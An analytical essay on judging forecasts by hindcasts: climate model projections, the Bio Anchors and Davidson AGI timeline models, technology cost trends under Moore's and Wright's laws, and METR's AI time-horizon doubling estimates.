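The reply is a good defence of the model, because most of scenario B's excess forcing came from the other gases, which Pielke treats as minor. His objection still matters to anyone who used the projection. A city engineer who planned for scenario B in 1988 would have prepared for too much warming, even though the model's physics was sound.

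### The count before and after the adjustment

Hausfather and colleagues call a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them includes zero. By this test, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed rise in temperature over time, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little. For implied TCR, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

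The adjustment improved five projections and worsened one. In 1970 J. Murray Mitchell predicted the later rise in temperature very accurately, but Schmidt explains that Mitchell's model was too sensitive and his forcing too low, so the errors cancelled out. Several other models of the 1970s had milder versions of the same problem. They ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which raised their projected warming, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which lowered it. These models would do well on a test of temperature alone, although they could have been badly wrong if the other gases had stopped increasing.

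The adjustment can also confirm that the error is in the model. A projection published in 1971 by Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider showed too little warming, and it still did not match observations after the adjustment. By 1975, Schneider had found that this was because their calculation left out some of the ways the atmosphere absorbs and redistributes heat. The new version he and a colleague published in 1981 had a response consistent with observations.

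The increase from 10 to 14 consistent projections overstates the improvement, since the average skill score was 0.69 both before and after the adjustment. Eight of the 17 projections scored better after it, eight scored worse, and one stayed the same. The count could rise without any gain in average skill because a projection is more easily consistent with an uncertain observation. Scientists know past forcing less precisely than past temperature, mainly because of uncertainty about airborne particles. For example, the skill of Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection fell from 0.84 to 0.51, with a range from slightly below zero to 0.94, yet it counted as consistent in both tests.

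According to Schmidt's article, 14 of 17 projections were "statistically indistinguishable from what actually occurred". That is true of the response to forcing, but the published temperatures were right in 10 of the 17.

Another commenter asked whether the old models' TCR matched the real climate's, since estimates using data from about 1940 onwards put the real figure at only about 1.3 °C. If those estimates are right, more of the old models were too sensitive. But those data include decades the modellers had already seen.

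Even so, the study is strong evidence that the models had captured something real about the climate. The researchers applied one formula to all 17 projections, so they could not choose which failures to excuse. "No change" was also a more demanding reference in 1970 than it would be today, because many scientists then thought the world had been cooling for decades.

### The Bio Anchors model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a report that used biology to forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The report is known as Bio Anchors because of this biological basis. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already used the basic method. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he estimated how many operations a second the human brain performs and predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in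 2010, when computers would match that number. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system. Developers had used about 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. If AGI needs some larger amount, and the available amount grows by a constant factor each year, then

years to wait = log(amount needed ÷ amount available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

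Nobody knew how much computation was needed, so Cotra made several guesses and took a weighted average. Some guesses started from the computation done by a human brain, with different assumptions about whether the AI would have to learn to plan over seconds or years. The most extreme guess counted the computation in all animal nervous systems throughout evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes the resulting gap as twelve orders of magnitude.

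The growth factor for effective compute was the product of three forecasts: how fast companies would increase their spending on the largest training run, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for the same result. Cotra's median date was about 2050. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude in 30 years takes an average growth factor of 10^(12/30), or about 2.5 a year.

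Tom Davidson published a successor in 2023, known as the Takeoff Speeds Model or Full Takeoff Model. He added a feedback loop in which AI takes over some of the work of AI research, which speeds up further progress. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, his best guess is that AI able to do every task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. His simulation's median time for crossing that gap was three years. According to Alexander, Davidson's changes moved the expected date of AGI from 2053 to 2043.

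### Replacing the inputs

In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model. He compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements, and Alexander also applied the comparison to Bio Anchors.

| Input | Cotra's forecast | Measured later |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | Close, according to Alexander | About 2.5x a year |
| Computation per dollar | Close, according to Alexander | 1.35x to 1.6x a year |
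| Length of training runs | Left out | Increased |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x a year | 3.0x a year |
| Effective compute | 3.6x a year, according to Alexander | 10.7x a year |

The measured 10.7 is the product of 3.0 for algorithms and about 3.6 for physical computation, which combines the first three rows. Crox used slightly different estimates and got about 12.

Cotra's spending forecast was good for its time. She expected the largest training run to cost $20 million at the end of 2020 and $1 billion by 2025. This was somewhat high, since Epoch AI estimated about $50 million for GPT-4 in 2022 and $400 million for GPT-4.5, released in 2025. But forecasters in a large 2022 tournament, two years after her report, were much further off. Even the most aggressive of them expected only about $70 million in 2025. Putting the tournament's median inputs into Cotra's model would have moved her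 date from about 2050 to about 2090.

Alexander's figure of 3.6 for expected growth cannot be Cotra's average rate. At 3.6x a year, twelve orders of magnitude take 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6), or 21.6 years, which gives 2042 and not the 2050s. He may have copied the measured growth in physical computation by mistake, since it is also 3.6, or the figure may describe only the first few years, when Cotra expected spending to rise fastest. Her median date implies an average of about 2.5, which is also what Crox gives for the original settings of Davidson's model.

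The average of 2.5 can be split into 1.3 for algorithms and about 1.9 for physical computation. Correcting each part in turn and assuming constant growth from 2020 gives the following dates.

| Rates used | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to cross the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's average | 2.5x | 30 | 2050 |
| Alexander's version of her forecast | 3.6x | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Only physical computation corrected | 4.7x | 17.9 | 2038 |
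| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 5.8x | 15.8 | 2036 |
| Both corrected | 10.7x | 11.7 | 2032 |

Cotra's largest single error was in algorithmic progress. Correcting it alone brings the date forward by 14 years, but correcting physical computation alone brings it forward by 12, so on these figures Cotra made two errors of similar size. Alexander is referring to the first when he draws the lesson that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project". The last row assumes that growth of 10.7x a year can continue until 2032. Crox doubted this, because a training run on that path would soon need data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

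### How the algorithm forecast went wrong

Cotra took her estimate mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The amount halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year.

She then chose a slower rate, arguing that researchers can make quick progress on a narrow test they are targeting, while AGI might require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that some readers would prefer to adjust the figure in the opposite direction.

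If she had kept the rate of 1.7x, the constant-growth calculation would have given about 2044 instead of 2050. Her adjustment explains some of the error, but the study she relied on was a larger problem. It measured progress in matching a model from 2012, which was an easy task by 2019. Alexander reports that later research found that algorithmic progress was up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements.

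### Where the date of 2030 comes from

Alexander writes that when Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030, which "matches the current vibes". But Crox made two kinds of change. Updating the growth rates moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040, the default in the online version of the model, to late 2034. Reducing the effective compute required for AGI from 10³⁶ operations to about 2 × 10³² moved the date the rest of the way to 2030.

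Crox based this reduction on his estimate of what existing systems could do. Davidson's model assumes that going from AI that can do 1% of tasks to AI that can do all of them takes about a million times as much effective compute. If AGI needs 10³⁶ operations, AI should reach 1% at about 10³⁰. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 were at about 10²⁷, a thousand times lower, and could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He concluded that AGI must need much less computation than Davidson had assumed.

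This second change goes beyond conditional evaluation. It is like changing the 0.8 litres per degree in the heating oil example after seeing the bill. If Crox is right, the original model was wrong about what a given amount of effective compute can do. But the evidence is weak. Crox said his percentage was hard to ground in data and that the true figure could be as low as 0.25% or as high as 15%.

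A strict conditional evaluation of Davidson's model, which replaces only the growth rates, therefore gives late 2034 instead of 2040. That is a large change, but the date is still about four years later than the one Alexander uses to defend the method.

### Inputs that were part of the forecast

Hausfather and colleagues could replace the projected emissions with the actual ones because the climate modellers had never claimed to predict emissions. Hansen published three scenarios for this reason. But Cotra published a probability for each date, and her forecast of algorithmic progress was one of the four main parts of the calculation. Replacing that forecast with the progress that occurred leaves her largest error out of the check. It would be like correcting a climate model's mistake about how clouds respond to warming before judging its accuracy.

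Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air without measuring temperature, but researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much computation an old model and a new one need to reach the same performance. The corrected input therefore already contains information about how much AI has improved. Estimates of algorithmic progress are also uncertain. Some critics think Epoch AI's method overestimates it, and Crox used 1.5x a year in his conservative scenario. Combined with the measured growth in physical computation, that rate would change the result of the calculation above from 2032 to 2036.

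The most serious difference is that the climate study had a known outcome, the warming that thermometers recorded up to 2017, while nobody has yet observed the arrival of AGI. Alexander instead compares the recalculated date with the dates informed people now expect, which he says range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Those people have seen the same growth rates, and some of them use models descended from Cotra's, so agreement between their dates and a rerun of her model partly reflects a shared method. Present opinion has also changed before, as Moravec's did, and may change again.

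Some of Alexander's critics make the same mistake in the other direction. One reply to his article argues that a forecast should be judged only by whether it was correct, and that Cotra's was wrong. That may turn out to be true, but the reply also relies on present opinion, since Cotra's median of 2050 left about a 50% chance of later dates.

Critics have a better argument against Cotra's probabilities. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argued some years before Alexander's review that the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress. A range of values would have given early dates a higher probability. If AGI arrives around 2030, her forecast will score badly even though the corrected model looks good.

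### What else could have been wrong

Changing different parts of the model can produce the same early date. A commenter on an earlier comparison of Cotra's inputs kept all her growth rates, replaced only her estimate of the computation needed for AGI, and got a median of about 2030. So a rerun that reaches 2030 with new growth rates cannot show that the growth rates were the main error.

In a comment that Alexander later highlighted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph questioned the estimate of how much compute was needed. Cotra had guessed that AI would be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparing other technologies with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that these comparisons have little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given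 much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

This matters more after the correction. Over 20 years, algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed by a factor of about 190 at 1.3x a year, and by a factor of about 3.5 billion at 3x a year. An estimate of the computation needed that would have been the same in either year cannot be right for both, and the faster rate makes the contradiction far larger. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everybody had missed it.

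Other critics defend Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who rejected the whole approach in 2021. Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, partly because he thought researchers would find new methods that her calculation left out. Alexander replies that progress has mostly followed the old trends. He sees one exception, around 2024, when developers began to improve results by letting models work for longer on each answer, but he considers it too small to affect a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. One critic thinks this is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. The critic argues that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Another reader sided with Alexander, arguing that the extra work on each answer soon costs more than hiring a person.

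Critics also dislike the more extreme anchors. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancel out, so using only the most plausible one hardly changes the date. Critics reply that if a method produces an estimate from the nervous systems of worms, people should doubt its other estimates too. A rerun cannot settle this disagreement because it keeps all the anchors.

One commenter doubted that the rest of the model would have stayed the same. If Cotra had started with a higher rate of algorithmic progress, the commenter suggested, she might have felt pressure to adjust something else to keep the date reasonable. When she later moved her median to 2040, she gave about five reasons, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. Alexander thinks it unlikely that she chose her numbers to fit a date, since she had only one suitable study to work from and was open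 about how she had adjusted its result. The commenter admitted that the suspicion would be hard to disprove. Still, conditional evaluation is weaker for this kind of model than for a climate model, whose equations stay the same when a tester changes the emissions, because a person who chooses several uncertain numbers may choose all of them partly for the answer they produce.

Crox's version at least includes predictions that people can check before AGI arrives. In his central scenario, AI can do at least 20% of the tasks in AI research by the end of 2026 and half of them by the end of 2027. To test this, people would have to agree on how to count the tasks and decide in advance which changes in the inputs, such as a company pausing its training, would justify another rerun.

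## Hindcasts of technology costs

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but forecasts of technology costs can be checked against thousands of known outcomes. Price records for transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals go back decades, and one simple rule can produce a forecast for any of them. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) applied such a rule to 53 technologies, running hindcasts from every past year they could.

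Farmer and Lafond wanted to answer a sceptic who doubts that old trends will continue. Over 150 years, the inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three with no long-term trend. A solar module cost about $1,910 per watt in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. The sceptic asks why coal shouldn't become cheap over the next 20 years while solar becomes expensive again. In reply, they measured how far costs had strayed from such trends in the past.

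### Two versions of Moore's law

Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. People now use "Moore's law" more broadly for the idea that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, so that the logarithm of the cost follows a roughly straight line over time. Let y be the natural logarithm of the cost and μ its average change per year, called the drift. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year.

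Real costs do not follow the line exactly, and there are two ways to allow for this. The usual way is to fit a line to the data and treat each year's departure from it as a passing error:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift, in which each year's cost starts from the previous year's cost:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here e and n are random shocks. Suppose a device costs $100 and its price has been falling by 10% a year. After five years it should cost $59, but a shock in the fifth year raises the price to $71. Someone who assumes the price follows a fixed trend line expects the shock to pass and forecasts $53 for year six. Someone who assumes a random walk expects the shock to last, takes 10% off $71 and forecasts $64. The first forecast would be better if a factory fire caused the shock, and the second if the cause was a permanent rise in the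 price of a raw material.

The two versions also imply different forecast errors. If a forecaster knew the line exactly, her forecast for 20 years ahead would be as accurate as her forecast for next year. In a random walk the shocks add up, so her 20-year forecast is much less certain even if she knows the drift exactly. Most cost series are too short for a statistical test to show which version is right. Farmer and Lafond preferred the random walk because its forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

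### How the error grows

The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest observed log cost plus the estimated drift times the number of years:

forecast = y(t) + μ̂τ

The forecast starts from the latest observation, like an initialised prediction. The estimated drift μ̂ is the average of the last m yearly changes in log cost. The intermediate values cancel, so μ̂ is the difference between the latest log cost and the log cost m years earlier, divided by m. Farmer and Lafond mostly used m = 5, which needs only six years of data.

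The error of this forecast has two sources. Shocks will hit the cost in each of the next τ years. If K is the standard deviation of one year's shock, and the shocks are independent, their sum has a variance of τK². The forecaster also has the drift slightly wrong. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and she multiplies the average by τ, so this source contributes τ²K²/m. The first source depends on future shocks and the second on past ones, so they are independent and their variances add:

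mean squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

A tester who wants to compare technologies has to divide each error by K, because a miss of 30% would be enormous for milk and ordinary for memory chips. But the tester has to estimate K from the same few changes. Sometimes those years happen to be calm, the estimate comes out much too small, and the divided error looks huge. On average this raises the squared error by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3):

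mean squared normalised error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

For a five-year window the factor is 4/2, or 2. One year ahead, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 0.2) = 2.4.

| Years ahead | From future shocks (τ) | From the wrong drift (τ²/5) | Result, 5-year window | Result, 16-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 18.8 |

A ten-year forecast from a five-year window has a mean squared normalised error of 60, so it typically misses by about 7.7 times the estimated size of one year's shock. With this short window, error in the estimated drift is a minor problem one year ahead, matters as much as the future shocks at five years, and causes two thirds of the error at ten. A longer window reduces the drift error but not the error from future shocks, so even with unlimited past data the mean squared normalised error at ten years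 would be 10.

### One error distribution from many short series

A typical series in the collection has only 15 or 20 yearly values, far too few to test a claim about ten-year forecasts, because the forecasts from a single series overlap and share the same shocks. But the formula doesn't depend on the drift or the size of the shocks. If it is right, the errors for milk, memory chips and polystyrene should all follow the same distribution once each is divided by the estimated K and by the square root of τ + τ²/m. For a five-year window, this is Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which resembles a normal curve with fatter tails.

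Farmer and Lafond pooled the technologies and made 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead. These amount to far fewer than 6,391 independent tests. To find out how much the results could vary by luck, Farmer and Lafond simulated copies of the whole collection, with the same lengths, drifts and shock sizes, and ran the same hindcasts on them. They could then check whether the real errors fell within the simulated range.

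With independent shocks they did not. The real squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted, so Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock carry over into the next year:

y(t) − y(t − 1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t − 1)

Shocks that carry over from one year to the next are autocorrelated. If θ is 0.63, a shock that raises the log cost by 0.10 this year raises it by another 0.063 next year. One likely reason for the carry-over is that many of the figures are yearly averages. If a price jumps in October, this year's average rises a little and next year's rises much more, so one jump looks like two rises in a row.

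Over long periods and with a long window, the carry-over multiplies the squared error by (1 + θ)² ÷ (1 + θ²), which is 1.9 for θ = 0.63. This formula is a poor approximation for a five-year window, so Farmer and Lafond used simulations instead. The correction changes only the width of the error band. Farmer and Lafond also tried using the carry-over to improve the forecast itself, but this reduced the squared errors by only a few per cent.

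The width of the forecast range can matter a great deal to someone using it. A forecast for solar modules, based on 33 yearly changes with an estimated drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, gave about a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Without the carry-over, the same calculation gives about 1%.

The choice of 0.63 is a weak point. Farmer and Lafond estimated θ separately for each technology, left out eight extreme values, and got an average of about 0.25. That value predicted smaller errors than the hindcasts showed, so they chose the value that best matched the hindcast errors and then tested it on the same hindcasts. They adjusted only this one number, and the model matched the errors well at nearly all of 20 horizons, as well as the shape of their distribution, which a wrong model might well have failed to do. Still, this carry-over is more than twice as strong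 as the individual series suggest, and it may be making up for something else, such as trends that change. Farmer and Lafond think the short series may give poor estimates of θ, and say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified.

### How well the forecasts did

With θ at 0.63, the hindcast errors grew with the horizon much as the model predicted. At one and two years ahead they were somewhat larger than predicted, but still within the range of the simulations. At long horizons, costs tended to end up slightly higher than forecast. Chance could explain this for forecasts of up to 11 years. Beyond that there is some evidence of a real bias, but few series are long enough to test it.

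Several of the series contain structural breaks, where a cost starts to fall faster or slower. Farmer and Lafond did not model the breaks or report a separate score for the series that had them. The errors from those series count towards the average, so they claim that breaks were not large and common enough to make the forecasts useless.

The errors fell as the window grew from 4 changes to 16, by roughly as much as they would if each technology's drift were constant. If trends changed often, old data would mislead the forecaster, and a short window would work better than a long one. The result is therefore further evidence, which suggests that trends are fairly stable on average. But for a single technology, a forecaster who sees five calm years just before a break will still publish a band that is much too narrow.

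### Which technologies were in the test

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept only those whose average yearly change in cost was below zero and statistically significant at the 10% level. This removed 13, including crude oil, petrol, cane sugar, American corn and nuclear electricity.

They applied this test to each full series, including the later years that the hindcasts were meant to predict, so a forecaster in 1970 could not have used it. Suppose a cost falls by 10% a year for ten years and then rises at the same rate for ten more. The average change is about zero, so the test would probably exclude this technology, and with it a forecast from year ten that would have been badly wrong. The selection therefore makes the method look more accurate by removing some of the worst possible cases.

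Excluding 13 of the 66 technologies probably inflates the method's apparent accuracy less than that number suggests. The rule can forecast steadily rising costs as easily as falling ones, and the cost of nuclear electricity rose by an average of 0.13 a year on the log scale. The rule can also handle a price that wanders around the same level, as long as its shocks stay about the same size. Only technologies whose direction changed would have produced unusually large errors. Farmer and Lafond checked their results by repeating the analysis on random halves of the collection, but they drew these from the 53 remaining technologies, so the check cannot show how the method would have performed on the other 13. Running the hindcasts on all 66 would show this.

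An earlier stage of selection may matter more. Most of the data came from a database that researchers assembled from whatever published studies were available, and people seldom publish the cost history of a product that failed. Many of the series cover industrial chemicals and stop in the early 1970s because they come from a single book, which the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. A change in oil prices could have affected many of those chemicals at once, which would make them less independent as tests.

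Long series also have a large influence. The number of possible forecasts grows roughly with the square of a series' length, so the 79-year series for American milk accounts for 2,701 of the 8,212 forecasts, about a third. Farmer and Lafond report that the results are similar when every technology has equal weight.

### Time or production

Moore's law predicts cost from time alone. Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, after studying aeroplane manufacturing. Wright's law says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. The cost of solar modules falls by about 23% per doubling.

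*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) ran hindcasts of six such laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The paper treated shocks as temporary deviations from a trend line. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison with shocks that accumulate, using 51 of the 53 technologies from the earlier study.

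Forecasting a 2010 cost with Wright's law requires knowing how many units manufacturers will have made by then. Lafond and colleagues used actual production figures, so their test of Wright's law is a conditional evaluation. Their Moore's law forecasts did not use this information. Even so, Wright's law did only slightly better, and the difference was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare.

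This is because cumulative production usually grows at a steady rate. If its logarithm grows by r each year, and the log cost changes by ω for each unit increase in that logarithm, then the log cost changes by a constant ω × r each year, as in Moore's law. For solar modules, ω is −0.380 and r is 0.318. Their product is −0.121, which matches the average yearly change in log cost that Lafond and colleagues measured directly.

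Production can be erratic, but cumulative production grows more smoothly. For benzene, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.114 for production and 0.012 for cumulative production. Some of that smoothness may come from the method. Most of the records begin after production did, so Lafond and colleagues estimated the earlier output by assuming steady growth, which brings cumulative production closer to the case in which the two laws agree.

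The laws have very different implications for policy. A government can bring down the cost of solar power by subsidising it if production causes costs to fall, but not if costs simply fall with time. Falling costs could also cause production to rise, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Hindcasts cannot separate these explanations when production rises steadily over time. Separating them would require more cases in which production suddenly sped up or stopped.

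Anyone who uses Wright's law for a real forecast also has to forecast production. *From Sputnik to Starship* projects that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. The projection assumes that the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year, its average rate between 2010 and 2025. The study starts the average in 2010 because a test for structural breaks suggests that costs have fallen faster with experience since then. A forecaster in 2010 would not have known about the break and would have had to use the older, slower trend.

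### Experts and models

Farmer and Lafond offer their method as a benchmark for other forecasts. They mention that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, but one case of poor forecasting cannot show that a simple rule is better than an expert.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made a more systematic comparison in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took six energy technologies for which researchers had already asked experts to predict costs, with uncertainty ranges. They then reconstructed what four models based on Moore's or Wright's law would have predicted from various past years, and compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

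According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the models' 90% ranges were much more likely than the experts' to contain the actual cost. The models' median forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, which matters because a forecaster can always capture the outcome by giving a very wide range. When Meng and colleagues produced new forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. Studies in this field commonly find overconfidence. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) say in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that outcomes fall outside experts' ranges too often.

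The comparison isn't quite fair to the experts, because they made their forecasts before the outcome and the researchers ran the models afterwards. Both laws are decades old and leave little room for adjustment, so the models' advantage from hindsight is probably small. It would be larger for a complicated model with many settings. The sample is also very small, and the forecasts covered at most ten years. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

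Both the experts and the models expected too little progress. Their median forecasts of 2019 costs were too high for five of the six technologies. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* suggests that this was because government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the five errors had a common cause and are closer to one independent error than to five. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite bias, slight optimism at long horizons, so here too the bias is not constant.

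*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that wind energy costs fell much faster after 2015 than experts surveyed that year had predicted. Experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be about half what the 2015 survey had predicted, partly because costs had already fallen. They treated the unexpected fall as permanent, as one would when forecasting with a random walk.

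Experts may do better if they rate a technology's characteristics instead of forecasting its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. Experts rate how complex a technology is and how much it must be adapted for each customer, and the researchers then look up how quickly costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. This could help with new technologies that have no cost history. In a check against past costs of onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83% to 100%. But anyone who rates solar panels today already knows how cheap they became, and may judge them simpler as a result.

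### From costs to AI

The most useful idea for AI forecasting is to estimate the size of forecast errors from many technologies. Six years of data on one AI trend are little evidence of how often such trends break, but forecasters can use older trends to measure how far forecasts from six years of data usually miss. The error formula also gives a forecaster reason to widen her range quickly as she looks further ahead, particularly if her data cover a short period.

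AI may be hard to forecast even compared with these technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies with faster progress also had larger shocks. The fastest of their 53 technologies was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every 300 days. Its yearly shocks had a standard deviation of 0.83 on the log scale, so a typical shock multiplied or divided the cost by 2.3. METR's time horizon has doubled even faster. If the two measures are comparable at all, AI is progressing faster than any technology on which anyone has tested the method.

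The largest obstacle to applying this method to AI is finding a stable unit of measurement. A dollar per kilowatt-hour, adjusted for inflation, means much the same in 1960 and 2010, but other costs are harder to compare over time. Farmer and Lafond point out that television sets improved enormously, so the price of a set understates the progress, and that cleaner and safer power stations cost more. They kept such series because excluding them would have left few. Measures of AI ability are even less stable. Benchmark scores have a ceiling, so they can't follow a random walk with constant drift for long.

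The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance would be more like the data that Farmer and Lafond used. But progress towards an old target can be much slower than progress at the frontier, as Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress showed. Benchmark series are also harder to pool, because the same few models set the records on most benchmarks. Fifty benchmark series from the same five years are therefore much weaker evidence than the cost histories of fifty technologies.

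## Hindcasts of AI capability trends

Records of AI ability are short and overlap, but researchers have run hindcasts on them. One group used the results to choose a method for a real forecast, whose target date has now passed.

### One hindcast, step by step

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives it a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes, so it completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Kwa and colleagues had found that the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days. If that rate continued, then

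predicted horizon = 60 minutes × 2^(days since 24 February 2025 ÷ 207)

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days later. That is 1.67 doublings, which gives a predicted horizon of 3 hours 11 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the model's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes.

The measured horizon is 3.8 times the prediction, a miss of log₂(719 ÷ 191) = 1.9 doublings. At the old rate, 1.9 doublings take 13 months, so AI reached a 12-hour horizon about 13 months earlier than predicted. The same formula gives predictions for three models that came out in between.

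| Model | Release | Predicted horizon (minutes) | METR's estimate (minutes) | Miss in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 71 | 121 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 104 | 214 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 320 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 191 | 719 | 1.9 |

All four predictions were too low, but their errors are not independent because they all start from the same 60-minute estimate. METR's confidence interval for that estimate runs from 32 to 106 minutes. Starting from 106 minutes would raise the last prediction to 338 minutes, which is still 1.1 doublings too low.

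The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 are not fully comparable. METR published the Opus 4.6 figure after correcting a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A bigger problem is the shortage of long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the rest. About one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four, so the tasks with the longest listed times probably take less time than listed. One rough correction would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, or half a doubling, though METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

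A few tasks can also change the result substantially. When METR excluded its public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would reduce the miss to 1.2 doublings. Most of the difference came from five machine-learning tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 had always failed and Opus 4.6 always completed. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at this kind of work.

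Improving a model's results can also shorten the time horizon estimated from the fitted curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

One of the main developers of the time horizon measure writes in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that many people overstate its precision. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critical article, points out that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any one model's time horizon, because a set of tasks that is too easy raises every model's horizon. A miss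 of 1.9 doublings for one model is therefore weaker evidence than a change in the trend.

### Choosing a doubling time

Other estimates of the doubling time were available in 2025 besides the 207-day figure. Kwa and colleagues got 143 days from 2024 models alone, and about 70 days when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified. In January 2026 METR published new estimates from a larger set of tasks. Since the starting horizon is one hour, each doubling time gives a simple prediction for 5 February 2026.

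| Trend | Doubling time (days) | Predicted horizon (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 estimate, all models since 2019 | 207 | 3.2 |
| 2025 estimate, models of 2024 | 143 | 5.4 |
| 2025 estimate, SWE-bench Verified | about 70 | 31 |
| 2026 estimate, models since 2019 | 196.5 | 3.4 |
| 2026 estimate, models since 2023 | 130.8 | 6.3 |
| 2026 estimate, models since 2024 | 88.6 | 15.0 |

A doubling time of 97 days would have given exactly the right prediction, and anyone who already knows that can find a defensible reason to choose a figure close to it. The last three rows are not hindcasts from February 2025, because METR estimated them using models released as late as November. Even the 207-day estimate includes o3, which OpenAI released in April. Including o3 should have helped the prediction, since o3 was above the trend, but the prediction was still too low.

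Kwa and colleagues had seen signs of faster progress. They calculated about a 0.6% probability that o3 would be so far above the long-run trend by chance, and wrote that growth might have sped up since 2024. But they also fitted a trend to the models of 2023 to 2025, excluding the shortest tasks, and found that it matched progress since 2019, which supported the slower rate.

Starting a forecast from a newer model does not help much if the assumed growth rate is wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra notes that the trend since 2019 would have raised the best time horizon from about five hours in January 2026 to somewhat less than 20 by the end of the year, or about two doublings. Opus 4.6 achieved more than half of those doublings within weeks.

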